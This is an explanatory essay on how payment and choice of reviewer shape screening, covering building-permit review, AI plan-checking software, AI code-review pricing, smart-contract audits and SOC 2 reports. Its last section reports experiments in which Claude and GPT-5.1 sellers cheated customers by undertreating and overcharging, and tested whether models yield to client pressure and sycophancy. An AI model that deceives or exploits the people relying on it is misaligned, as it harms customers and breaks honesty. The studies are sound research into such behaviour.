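Florida law limits needless rounds of plan review by the city. An official who objects to sealed plans must cite the code sections the plans violate. After its first notice of incomplete paperwork, the city may not raise new paperwork problems in later rounds. The statute places no similar limits on private providers, so owners rely on their freedom to leave a provider.

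These rules should produce more leniency than unneeded work. Cities must publish their audit results for the previous two quarters, but those results cannot be used to test this prediction because the auditors may not check whether the reviews were right.

### Narrower rules in California and Utah

California's AB 253, passed in 2025, lets applicants hire a reviewer only when the city is slow. According to San Diego's guide for applicants, *AB 253*, the law covers new residential projects of one to ten units with no occupied floor more than 40 feet above the ground. Applicants can hire a reviewer if the city estimates that its review will take more than 30 business days, or if it goes that long without commenting or signing off. When San Diego published the guide, its estimates for such projects were all within the limit, so applicants there could hire a reviewer only after an unexpected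 delay.

The reviewer must have no financial interest in the permit or in preparing the plans. The law lets the applicant hire the reviewer, so an ordinary review fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, but a fee due only if the city issues the permit probably would. The rule therefore seems to remove F but not s·V, because applicants can still prefer reviewers known for leniency.

A California reviewer provides an affidavit stating whether the plans comply and, if they do not, lists the necessary changes, whereas Florida's affidavit is only for plans that comply.

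San Diego keeps more control than a Florida city. It takes up to ten business days to examine the private report, continues its own reviews in other areas, and carries out every inspection. According to the guide, city inspectors may first discover problems during construction, and the builder will then have to fix them. Applicants therefore have a reason to want an accurate review, since a careless approval could lead to expensive changes on site.

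California extended private review to some business premises in 2026. AB 2418 became law on 30 September and applies until 2032, according to CalMatters' *AB 2418* (2026). It entitles applicants to private review after a delay of 30 business days, instead of 50 days. They can then ask the city to hire a private reviewer, and may hire one directly only if the city finds that nobody suitable is available. The reviewer will therefore answer to the city in most cases.

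For restaurant remodels, by contrast, a 2025 law called AB 671 lets the applicant hire the reviewer from the start. The plans count as approved if the city does not decide within 20 business days, according to *AB 2418* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the newer bill. Researchers could compare how many faults city inspectors later find under the two laws, although restaurants are harder to build than small offices.

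Rules included in the Utah Legislature's *Building Inspection Amendments* (2026) require a city that cannot inspect a building within three business days to let the applicant pick a firm from a list the city has approved. In larger counties, the list must contain at least three firms. The city pays for the inspection, but a firm gets the work only if an applicant picks it, so it still has a reason to please applicants.

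The bill, HB 470, would have let people who were altering their own single-family homes use private inspectors even if there had been no delay. It would also have required cities to approve the plans if a licensed inspector stated that they complied. A House committee rejected a motion to recommend the bill on 17 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Building Inspection Amendments* (2026). The committee sent it back to the Rules Committee on 4 March, according to the Utah House of Representatives' *Notice of Bill Returned to Rules Committee* (2026).

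Citizen Portal's *Committee rejects bill to let homeowners choose third‑party plan review and inspections* (2026), a machine-written summary of the February hearing, reports that supporters described long delays, including a six-month plan review, but had no statewide data. A committee member cited an analysis of 129,000 inspections in 2024, which found that cities completed 99.8 percent within three days. The analysis covered only site inspections, so it is not evidence about plan review times. The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's *2024 Periodic Review* (2025) also found that inspections were usually prompt, but builders told the office that permitting and plan review caused the major delays.

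### The case for private review

Supporters of private review mostly argue that it is faster. The Associated General Contractors, a trade group that backed AB 2418, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that long and unpredictable reviews raise costs and disrupt schedules. If a month's delay costs a builder $5,000 in loan interest, a $2,000 private review that saves a month is worth buying even if the reviewer is as strict as the city. The popularity of private reviewers is therefore not evidence that builders want leniency.

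Letting builders choose their reviewer can also protect them from unreasonable public officials. Builders told the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review that they often complied with questionable demands instead of appealing, because appeals could take more than 90 days and they feared retaliation. A builder who could hire another reviewer would not need to appeal.

Supporters can also argue that private reviewers have more to lose from a mistake. Public building departments usually have legal immunity, while private reviewers can be sued and must often carry insurance. The California committee agreed that making the people who check the plans liable for them was sensible. But AB 2418 also requires the applicant to cover claims against the city. The committee warned that people harmed by an unsafe building might recover less if the applicant was a small business that could not pay.

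Florida's insurance rules only partly solve this problem. Providers whose policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force must keep them for at least five years after the review. If a defect appears in the eighth year, the policy may have lapsed. Delay also weakens the deterrent, just as it makes reputation a slow check on agencies that rate long-term bonds.

### Private inspectors in England and Australia

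In England, the Building Act 1984 let builders choose private firms for building control, which includes checking plans and visiting sites. According to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up to review the system, the National House Building Council was the only private inspector until a wider register opened in 1997. The panel reports that many developers then moved to private firms, which offered speed and commercial flexibility, and that in 2012 and 2013 the government dropped several requirements to notify local authorities at key stages of construction.

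A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that private inspectors had "a commercial incentive to acquire and retain clients", which conflicted with their duty to the public. Local authorities had a similar conflict because they competed with private firms for work. Florida's cities may face this pressure too, since they lose fees when owners choose private providers.

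The local council, Kensington and Chelsea, was responsible for building control at Grenfell Tower, which means Grenfell is not an example of a lenient private inspector. The inquiry found that this role conflicted with the council's role in leading large building projects, so public employment did not make the screener independent. The inquiry's findings about private inspectors concern their incentives and relationships with clients, and do not measure how many more unsafe plans private firms passed than councils did.

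The government has since stopped developers of higher-risk buildings, mainly tall blocks of flats, from choosing their building control authority. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new Building Safety Regulator fills that role. Inspectors must also register. When the panel reported in May 2026, developers of most other buildings could still choose between a local authority and about 80 private firms.

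The *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), published by the UK government, recommends eventually ending developers' choice of who checks their work. Fewer, larger bodies that answer to the public would make the legal decisions, although private firms could still provide other services. In the meantime, developers could state a preference. The government released an initial response alongside the report.

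The panel also found some evidence that private firms were charging too little and inspecting too little, sometimes under pressure from clients. Several firms later closed, and local authorities had to take over their unfinished projects. A low flat fee can lead to too few inspections even if nobody asks for leniency, because a firm saves money on every visit it skips. Preventing developers from choosing their reviewer would not fix that unless the new fee covered a proper inspection.

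Australia also lets some builders choose private certifiers. The Utah office cited a 2010 study by Jeroen van der Heijden that compared building control in Australia and Canada. The study found that relying more on private inspectors can make regulation more effective and efficient, but often makes it less accountable and fair. Private firms may take the large, profitable jobs and leave small ones to public departments, which then lack the money to do them well. The office also warned that letting builders select their own inspectors could lead to unsafe construction, and advised Utah to keep public control.

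### Fees and unneeded corrections

The table below uses invented but plausible figures to compare the profit from an extra round of plan review under four ways of charging. It assumes that an extra round takes a person four hours and costs the firm $300 in wages, while software can do the same check for $5.

| Fee | Profit from an extra round by a person | Profit from an extra round by software |
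|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for the whole review | −$300 | −$5 |
| Percentage of the building's cost or of the city's permit fee | −$300 | −$5 |
| $150 for each hour worked | $300 | −$5, unless somebody bills time for it |
| $400 for each round | $100 | $395 |

A percentage fee has the same effect as a flat fee, except that it makes large projects more attractive if they don't take proportionately longer to check. Hourly fees reward people for working slowly, but software reduces that reward if the firm bills honestly for time.

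A contract can combine flat and hourly fees. If a flat fee covers two rounds of review and the firm charges by the hour after that, it loses money on the second round and makes money on the third. If third rounds were unusually common under such contracts, but not under purely flat fees, that would suggest the fee was affecting the reviews.

We have plenty of anecdotes about unneeded corrections, but most concern public officials. Builders in Utah complained more about inspectors demanding too much than too little. Some said they bid $10,000 to $15,000 more in places where departments enforced the code wrongly or inflexibly. Others said inspectors made them fix work that earlier inspections seemed to have approved. In the office's survey, 84 percent of inspectors worked directly for a government. A homeowner told Seattle officials that a contractor had to measure all the trees on the property,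 even though the trees were at the opposite end from the building work.

These stories come from people who pay for corrections and have little reason to complain about an easy pass. The stories don't show how common unneeded work is, but they suggest that reviewers can demand it even when they earn no fee from it. To blame private reviewers' fees for similar demands, we would need to compare private and public reviewers on similar plans.

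Seattle's counts of review rounds are a starting point for that comparison, but they cover only city reviewers and do not separate necessary rounds from unnecessary ones. The comparison still needs a count of private reviewers' comments and rounds, sorted by type of fee, and an independent judgment of which comments the code supported. Florida's law makes this evidence harder to collect, because a city cannot require an owner to submit the provider's contract to get a permit.

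### Who pays for plan-checking software

Several companies sell AI programs that compare plans with local building codes. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyer's Guide* (2026) reports that relatively few American cities were using them by mid-2026, though the number was rising fast. A person still makes the final decision in every case the guide describes. Hernando County used SwiftGov, one of these programs, to clear a backlog of about 6,000 applications after the hurricanes of 2024, and reported that review times fell from about 30 days to hours.

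Cities pay for some of these programs, and applicants pay for others. Naples approved $514,096 to license Blitz AI, and SwiftGov's contracts reportedly cost local governments between $50,000 and nearly $2 million. CivCheck is usually free to the city, and applicants pay a fee for each application it checks before submission. The city still chooses the program, so an applicant who pays for CivCheck cannot replace it with a more lenient competitor. The US patent office's search pilot similarly charged applicants for a search by the office's own software.

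Florida's single-trade reviews give applicants more influence over the software. The owner chooses the provider, and the provider chooses the program, so a program that passes more plans could help a provider win business. The statute does not require providers to disclose failed checks, so a provider could run the same plans through several programs and rely on the one that passed them. Correcting the plans and rerunning the check would be legitimate.

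A company that charges for each repeat check earns money whenever an unneeded objection sends an applicant back for another. The Florida League of Cities advises cities to make sure that the price includes repeat checks, as Blitz AI's does.

### Seattle's test of CivCheck

Seattle tested CivCheck between March and October 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Applicants neither used the software nor paid for it. The company's employees loaded real permit applications into CivCheck, and city reviewers compared its results with their own. The test therefore measured the software's accuracy, but not how a fee from applicants would affect it.

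One part of the test covered 29 applications that had recently passed intake screening. CivCheck ran 34 kinds of checks for missing or incomplete material. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting the applications, 35 of which those checks did not cover. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55 (87 percent), or 53 percent of all 90.

CivCheck also asked for a land survey in four cases where staff had used their discretion to waive the city's usual requirement. One site had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement, so the applicant would have paid for a survey that served no purpose.

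The other part of the test covered 57 applications in plan review, with 67 possible checks of the design. CivCheck made 1,262 checks in total and agreed with the reviewers' final decisions on 91.7 percent. It passed an item reviewers said needed correction in 6.4 percent of checks, or about 81 times, and flagged an item reviewers approved in 1.9 percent, or about 24 times. The City of Seattle calls the missed corrections "false positives" and the unneeded flags "false negatives", the reverse of how people often use those terms for a program that looks for faults.

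CivCheck's errors were thus more than three times as likely to be lenient as to create unneeded work. No applicant was paying, so fees cannot explain the difference. The overall agreement rate may also overstate how well the program finds faults. If reviewers wanted corrections on one item in ten, a program that passed everything would agree with them 90 percent of the time.

The comparison also treats the city's reviewers as correct, although they may have missed faults or asked for too much themselves. The company adjusted its checks during the test to match the reviewers more closely, so the program might do worse on applications from another city.

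Seattle estimated the time savings but did not measure them. The median application in the intake sample took 54.5 days to pass. The city calculated that this would fall to 29 days with the checks it tested, and to 8 days if CivCheck could automate every intake check. The report's headline saving of up to 46 days comes from the second figure. For plan review, the estimated time fell from 161 days to 146 if CivCheck prevented one round of review by two of the teams, and to 117 if it prevented one round by every team. These estimates all assume that applicants fix every problem CivCheck finds.

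The City of Seattle's shorter account, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, explains why finding most problems may not save much time. If CivCheck finds nine of ten faults, a city reviewer still has to send the plans back for the tenth. A company that wants to save its customers a full round of review therefore has good reason to add checks, but each one may also produce unneeded flags.

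Applicants were aware of that risk. Seattle interviewed 20 people, mostly builders, designers and small business representatives, and showed them a prototype without working AI. Most liked the idea of early feedback, but some feared that the program would become another hurdle. One architect worried that it would flag plainly compliant projects because it could not find the proof in the drawings. Nearly all the interviewees wanted it to be optional.

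Seattle recommended a larger, voluntary trial, limited to checking whether applications are complete. The city's 2026 budget includes money for it from the Construction and Inspections Fund. The report suggests that if the city later adopts the software more widely, it could pay for an applicant's first several checks and charge the applicant for any more. Recording how often the software raised unneeded objections before and after the fee began would help show whether the fee affected the results, provided that the company reported every change to its checks.

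## Software code review and security audits the developer buys

Most software projects review changes before accepting them, but the applicant usually pays nothing. A developer who wants to change a shared program copies its code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, asking the project's maintainers to merge the edits into the original. Automated tests usually run first. Reviewers then comment on particular lines, the developer answers or revises, and a maintainer merges or closes the request. In open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, many developers are strangers to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The relying parties are the people who run the program.

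AI can now write a pull request in seconds. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Many maintainers complain that they cannot keep up.

Reviewers also seem to trust AI-written changes less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked reviewers whether they would accept a revision without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written revision than a human one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. Experienced reviewers were no more or less wary than others. The survey covers only what reviewers say they would do. Studies of actual pull requests disagree about whether AI-written ones take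 more effort to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that studies using the same dataset reach opposite results, depending on which agents and projects they include.

### Deposits, fees and other ways to make contributors pay

The file-transfer project curl stopped paying people for reporting security flaws after a surge of AI-generated reports, each of which took hours to check, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. A bounty like curl's is the reverse of a screening fee, because the project pays the submitter for a correct report and charges nothing for a wrong one. Anyone who can produce reports for free therefore has reason to send in as many as possible.

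GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, has responded with controls that take up contributors' time or limit their access, rather than charging them money. Maintainers can now restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off. GitHub is also considering requiring contributors to first link their request to a described problem, and using software to sort submissions by how well they follow a project's guidelines. Some projects have gone further. Ghostty, a terminal program, is moving to invitation-only contributions, and a system called Vouch admits only people a trusted maintainer has vouched for. GitHub acknowledges that such restrictions can affect newcomers acting in good faith the most.

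In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, suggests giving each outside contributor one chance at a reviewer's attention. After that, the contributor would have to offer a "more costly signal" of being worth the time. He also advises maintainers who like a change to take it over and have an AI agent finish it, instead of sending it back for small corrections. A reviewer who has to make the corrections has little reason to ask for trivial ones.

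In a thread titled *Suggestion* on the forum for Godot, an open-source game engine, one user proposed that developers pay a $5 deposit with their first pull request. The project would hold the request for 30 days while somebody reviewed it. If the code was good, the developer would get the deposit back and could submit freely from then on. If it was defective or fraudulent, the developer would lose the deposit and the right to contribute.

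A small deposit can deter a lot of careless submissions. Suppose a developer values an accepted change at B, has a chance q of acceptance, and pays a deposit d. Leaving aside the time it takes to write the code, submitting is worthwhile if

q·B > (1 − q)·d,

which is the same as q > d/(B + d). If B is $10 and d is $5, the developer needs at least a one in three chance of acceptance. Somebody who submits AI-written patches with a 5 percent chance would lose $4.25 on average each time, while a careful developer with an 80 percent chance would still gain $7. Without the deposit, both would submit.

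Other forum users disliked the idea. One, who lived in a poor country and had no money, had recently submitted two changes they considered valuable to the engine. Others raised concerns about chargebacks, sanctions and the legal difficulty of holding deposits. A 30-day limit would also be hard to meet, because some Godot pull requests wait more than a year for review. One user thought the project was unlikely to adopt the plan. The ban seems harsher than the deposit, because a beginner who makes an honest mistake would lose any chance to improve.

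A refundable deposit changes which developers apply, but it gives the reviewer no financial stake in the verdict if nobody profits from keeping it. A fee paid to the reviewer can create such a stake, in favour of either extra rounds of review or leniency. The Godot proposal falls between the two, because the project would keep the deposits it refused to return. Five dollars would hardly sway a volunteer who had spent an hour reading code. But if software reviewed submissions for a few cents each, a project that rejected 1,000 of them would make almost $5,000. Giving forfeited deposits to an unrelated charity would deter careless contributors just as well without rewarding the project for rejections.

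### What AI review tools charge for

The owner of the code, not the contributor, usually pays for AI review. Vendors can charge a monthly price per developer (a "seat"), a price per review, or a price based on the computing used. Suppose a company with 20 developers opens 400 pull requests a month, and each review costs the vendor 50 cents in computing.

At $30 a seat, the vendor collects $600 and keeps $400 as profit after computing costs. Reviewing every request a second time would add $200 in costs and no revenue, so the vendor has reason to review once and use a cheap model. At $2 a review, the vendor's profit is $600. That profit doubles to $1,200 if needless comments lead developers to revise every request once more and the tool reviews the new version. If the vendor instead charges 50 percent more than its computing costs, it earns 25 cents on an ordinary review and 50 cents on one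 that uses twice as much computing. The vendor then earns more from longer reviews, whether they find more faults or are padded.

Charging per seat still leaves the vendor a reason to have its tool make needless comments. A manager deciding whether to renew may think a tool that rarely comments is doing nothing, so the vendor may tune it to comment often, even though no single comment earns money. Subscriptions should therefore reduce extra rounds of review more reliably than extra comments.

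Vendors have less reason to be lenient here, because the buyer usually has to fix whatever the tool misses. A developer in a hurry may prefer a tool that reports few faults, but the employer who pays for it generally wants to find them before customers do. The vendor's incentives could change if it also sells the program that writes the code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) notes that AI reviewers often check code from the same provider's agents. Such a provider could lose sales of its coding agent if its reviewer kept finding faults in the agent's work. It could also profit from reporting faults that the customer then pays to have the agent fix, much like a garage that both tests and repairs cars.

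### How developers respond to AI comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9 percent of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2 percent of Cursor's and 54.8 percent of Codex's.

Other studies have found much lower rates. Cynthia and colleagues cite one in which developers left 60 to 70 percent of AI comments unresolved. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large analysis in which developers addressed 60 percent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of AI comments, depending on the tool. Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. On GitHub, "resolved" means somebody closed the discussion, which a developer can do without changing any code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) looked for actual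 responses to more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools in 178 projects, and found that effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to a change if they were short and included code, or if a developer had asked for them.

Developers ignore far more comments than they dispute. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues found, only 1,056, or about 7 percent, received any reply. The researchers read 470 of those discussions. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong. One developer pointed out that the code already handled the supposed problem four lines earlier. The unanswered comments could include a larger share of bad ones, or just more that nobody read.

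Resolution rates are also a poor measure of whether comments were necessary. About 88 percent of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned code that didn't work properly, compared with 18 percent of Copilot's. Copilot more often suggested a different approach or better documentation. A developer may accept a suggestion to reword a note because it takes less time than arguing, so a tool that makes small, harmless requests can create unneeded work, the usual problem with credence goods, and still have a high resolution rate.

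Chowdhury and Ferdous studied 3,109 pull requests with review comments, drawn from a dataset of work by AI coding agents. Among requests that received no formal verdict, maintainers merged 45.2 percent of the 281 that only AI had reviewed and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They also searched the comments on 98 unmerged, AI-reviewed requests for words that indicate serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. In 60 percent of these, fewer than a third of the comments counted as useful.

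Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but their evidence is weak. They did not measure noise in the pull requests that maintainers merged, which may have been just as noisy. People may also be less likely to comment on a pull request that nobody wants, so lack of interest could explain both the missing human review and the failure to merge. A keyword search can also overlook useful comments. The study is still a useful check on vendors' claims. Qodo, which sells AI review, reports that 80 percent of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. That shows people comment less, but it is not evidence that the AI reviews code well.

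None of these studies compares tools by how their vendors charge, so they cannot show whether fees cause needless comments. Some of the projects may have used the tools for free. The reasons developers gave for rejecting comments suggest ordinary errors, especially where the tool lacked information about what the developers intended. Tools differ in their models and instructions as well as their prices, so comparing Copilot with Codex would not isolate the effect of the fee. A better test would follow one tool as its vendor switched customers from paying per seat to paying per review, without changing the software. If needless comments rose after the switch, the fee would be a likely cause.

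### Smart-contract audits

Companies buy code review mostly to find faults, but when they buy an audit or certificate they also want something to show other people. Smart-contract audits serve both purposes. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves money according to fixed rules. Decentralised finance (DeFi) projects use smart contracts to offer services such as lending and trading, and a flaw can let a thief take customers' money within minutes.

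The project chooses an auditor, and the two agree on what code the auditor will examine and which version. The auditor reads and tests that code, reports the faults, and often checks the project's corrections before issuing a final report. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025) gives a price range of $5,000 to more than $50,000, depending on complexity. The project can then advertise itself as audited to customers who could not judge the code themselves.

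Paid auditors do report faults. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) covers 23 audits by one security company, Trail of Bits. Each audit produced between 2 and 22 findings, with a median of 10, and the median audit took four person-weeks. These figures cover only one firm and don't show how many faults its auditors missed or left out. But developers have good reason to want an honest audit before launch, because a theft can destroy their business.

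Audited projects also seem to suffer fewer attacks. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, found that by the end of April 2022 attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited projects (4.1 percent) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5 percent). The audits may have prevented some attacks, but careful developers are probably also more likely to buy an audit.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) reports that 105 of 218 attacks and other incidents over four years, or 48 percent, affected projects that had already published an audit. This share means little unless we know how common audits are. In the 2022 data, 41 percent of the attacked projects had an audit, compared with 73 percent of all projects.

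In many of these cases, the auditor never examined the part that failed. Nine of the 12 largest losses at audited projects came from causes that smart-contract audits do not usually cover, such as stolen passwords or keys. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, studied this more systematically for 135 incidents in the first half of 2026 and found an earlier public audit for 68. The attack used something outside the scope of every audit in 46 of those cases and something within scope in 20, and there was too little public evidence to classify the other two. Incidents outside the scope caused 94.4 percent of the losses at audited projects, or 72.1 percent without the two largest. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, a security company that could benefit if projects bought broader checks.

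An audit with a narrow scope can mislead customers just as a lenient one can, even if the auditor is honest. A project can pay for a careful review of its safest code and leave out the system that controls its keys. The auditor's reputation suffers little if the unexamined part fails, so fear of scandal does not push auditors to insist on a wider review. Customers could protect themselves by reading the scope, but many see only the word "audited".

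The 20 failures within scope are a better but imperfect measure of auditors' work, because the auditor may have either missed the flaw or reported it to a project that did not fix it. Researchers have not compared auditors chosen by projects with auditors assigned to them, a comparison the Gujarat trial made for pollution audits. The evidence therefore shows that audits leave large gaps, but it does not show that payment makes auditors lenient.

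### How a start-up buys a SOC 2 report

Developers care more about passing when they buy a SOC 2 report, which describes how a company protects its customers' data. Large companies often ask for one before buying software from a start-up. The start-up pays for the report, and the customer relies on it. Only a certified public accountant (CPA) can sign one, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has suitable safeguards and whether they work.

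Dozens of companies now sell software that helps with the process. The start-up connects its systems to the software, which collects evidence such as settings and access records. An auditor examines that evidence, tests the safeguards and signs the report. The start-up may find its own auditor, but according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, some software vendors have built networks of accounting firms and refer customers to them. Some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours.

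These referrals give the vendor a lot of influence over the auditor. Suppose an auditor makes $2,000 a year from one start-up, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The expected loss is $600. If the vendor's referrals bring in $200,000 a year, and the same report raises the chance that the vendor stops sending clients by 2 points, the auditor loses another $4,000 on average. The vendor is then the most important client in the earlier inequality, s·V > p·D, even though the report does not identify it as a client.

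The Journal of Accountancy quotes auditors who say that some high-volume firms issue reports identical apart from the client's logo. The AICPA publishes the journal, and the accountants it quotes have a reason to criticise cheap reports because they compete with those firms. Vendors reply that their software makes SOC 2 more efficient and available to more companies. Both could be right, since software can save hours of collecting screenshots while an auditor still needs just as long to assess them.

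The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes guidance on contract terms that worry the profession's ethics staff. Some vendors sell the software and the audit as one package and set the auditor's fee. Others impose deadlines, ask to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or bar the auditor and vendor from disparaging each other. A vendor that promises a "clean audit" may put the auditor in breach of the profession's advertising rules. The guidance tells auditors to turn down arrangements that compromise their independence, but an auditor who refuses may lose the referrals to one who accepts.

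Customers who ask for the report can provide some check on its quality, because they normally get to read it and can reject one that looks like a template. But customers who only need a report on file may not read it closely.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sells this kind of software, of helping its clients obtain false reports. Sherry describes the main allegations in *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc. The writer, who claimed to work for a former client, said that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors in India had approved reports without properly checking them. The writer also pointed to hundreds of leaked reports that allegedly used identical language.

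Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it does not issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test each client's safeguards and write the final opinion. According to Delve, clients could choose their own auditor or one from its network. It also said that shared standards produce similar wording, and that its prepared documents were templates for clients to edit, not evidence.

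Several of Delve's clients moved to other vendors or ordered new checks. One of them, the dictation company Wispr Flow, said an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation". MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. One of Delve's founders called this "parting ways".

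Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and said the company had grown too quickly to meet its own standards. He offered free repeat audits and said Delve was removing some auditors from its network. He also said the accuser had stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign. Sherry notes speculation that the accuser had links to a competitor.

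These reports do not settle whether the allegations are true. Even by Delve's own account, though, it decided which auditors belonged to its network, and so could affect their future income. A vendor can use that power to drop careless auditors, as Delve says it did, or strict ones. The case also provides little evidence about AI as a screener. The accuser claimed that the product relied mainly on forms and templates, while Delve said its software automated much of the work but people made the final judgment.

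If a report is false, the start-up's customers may be at risk without knowing it. The security research firm IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies which relied on flawed reports could face legal liability. This weakens the deterrent for auditors and vendors, since others may bear part of the penalty.

The main professional check on SOC 2 auditors is peer review, in which other accountants examine a firm's work. Firms in the AICPA's programme have a review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that examining one SOC 2 engagement was often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers may now check about five engagements for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests if timelines look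 unreasonable or there are other warning signs. Experts also recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

Comparing five reports is a good way to catch a firm that copies all of them, but it is much less likely to catch one that does honest work for most clients and overlooks a serious weakness for a few.

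## What language models do when placed in the screener's role

Money can affect the verdicts of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and much new review software. The model earns no fee and has no client to lose, but people with an interest in the result build it, choose it and write its instructions. It drifts if it starts to pass more unqualified applicants, or to raise more needless objections, while the written standard stays the same.

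A vendor can cause drift toward leniency on purpose, through the instructions or the pass mark, or by accident, by choosing updates based on renewals or customer ratings. Suppose 90 percent of applicants who pass renew their subscriptions, but only 70 percent of those who fail do. A version of the screener that fails 20 percent of applicants keeps 86 percent of its customers, and one that fails 10 percent keeps 88 percent. A vendor that tries both and keeps the one with more renewals will release the more lenient version, even if nobody looks at the pass rate.

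Applicants can also get lenient verdicts from honest programs, by choosing among vendors or resubmitting until they pass. The model itself may also tend to please its user, which is known as sycophancy. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) reports that earlier research traced sycophancy to training on people's preferences, which reward agreement.

The evidence comes from experiments that give a model a role and then change its instructions, its boss or the person putting pressure on it. No published field study has yet isolated the effect of who pays for an AI screener.

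### Models that sell treatments to customers who cannot judge them

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in a credence-goods market like the car-repair example. Four sellers competed for four customers. Each customer had an even chance of having a major or a minor problem. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only a minor problem, while the expensive one cost 6 and fixed either. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. Claude received either no stated goal or one of three instructions: to maximise the seller's payoff, to care only about fairness between seller and customer, or to maximise their combined payoff.

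With no rules on sellers, Claude often planned to cheat when it had no stated goal. When its goal was the seller's payoff, it gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. It was mostly honest when its goal was fairness or the combined payoff. By comparison, 15 to 20 percent of human sellers overcharged.

The better goals did not work under every set of rules. When customers could see which treatment they had received, Claude with the fairness goal still gave the cheap treatment to about half of the customers with a major problem. When sellers had to fix every problem, Claude with the combined-payoff goal overcharged 92 percent of the time. Overcharging moves money from customer to seller without changing their combined payoff, so that goal did not rule it out.

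One result weakens the case for equal markups, which in theory let sellers be honest without losing profit. After Erlei gave Claude records of 300 choices by human customers, Claude set prices of 4 and 8, which earned a profit of 2 on either treatment. Its goal was still the seller's payoff, and it still gave everybody the cheap treatment, though it gained nothing by this. Removing the financial reason to cheat may therefore not be enough to prevent cheating if a program's instructions favour one side.

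In another experiment, people could have Claude sell for them and choose its goal. When the goals were hidden and there were no rules, 53 percent of customers went to a seller whose Claude maximised the seller's payoff. When customers could see the goals, only 11 percent did, and the market's total income rose from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum. Those customers wanted honest treatment, but an applicant who wants an easy pass could use the same information to find a lenient screener. Disclosure would therefore help only if it reached the relying party.

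In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran similar markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, some lasting 16 rounds. When its goal did not include the customer, GPT-5.1 planned to undertreat nearly everyone with a major problem. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds helped only a little. The fairness goal almost ended undertreatment but led to much more overtreatment.

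A concern for fairness can lead a seller to do unneeded work. If the cheap treatment is priced at 3 and the expensive one at 7, a customer with a minor problem gains 7 from the cheap treatment and the seller gains 1. With the expensive treatment, the customer gains only 3 and the seller still gains 1. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 2, but only because the customer is worse off.

In both experiments, the models were told to play a participant with a payoff and to find a strategy. Commercial review software normally has no payoff in its instructions. The results show how a model may behave when given a seller's interests, but not whether it would adopt them on its own.

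### Pressure from a client and loyalty to a boss

Wang tested newer models in a role closer to screening. Each model acted as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for expected losses. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000 for unpaid customer bills, while the audit team expected at least $1.9 million. In a follow-up message, Wang told the model that somebody considered the estimate too high or too low, but gave no new evidence. The experiment covered 9,050 follow-up trials across 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

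When the client's chief financial officer called the estimate too high, no version of GPT-6 lowered it in any trial, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials, and two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, did so in about a quarter. When the officer also hinted at a job with the client, the models revised their estimates less, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models nearly always flagged the hint as a threat to their independence.

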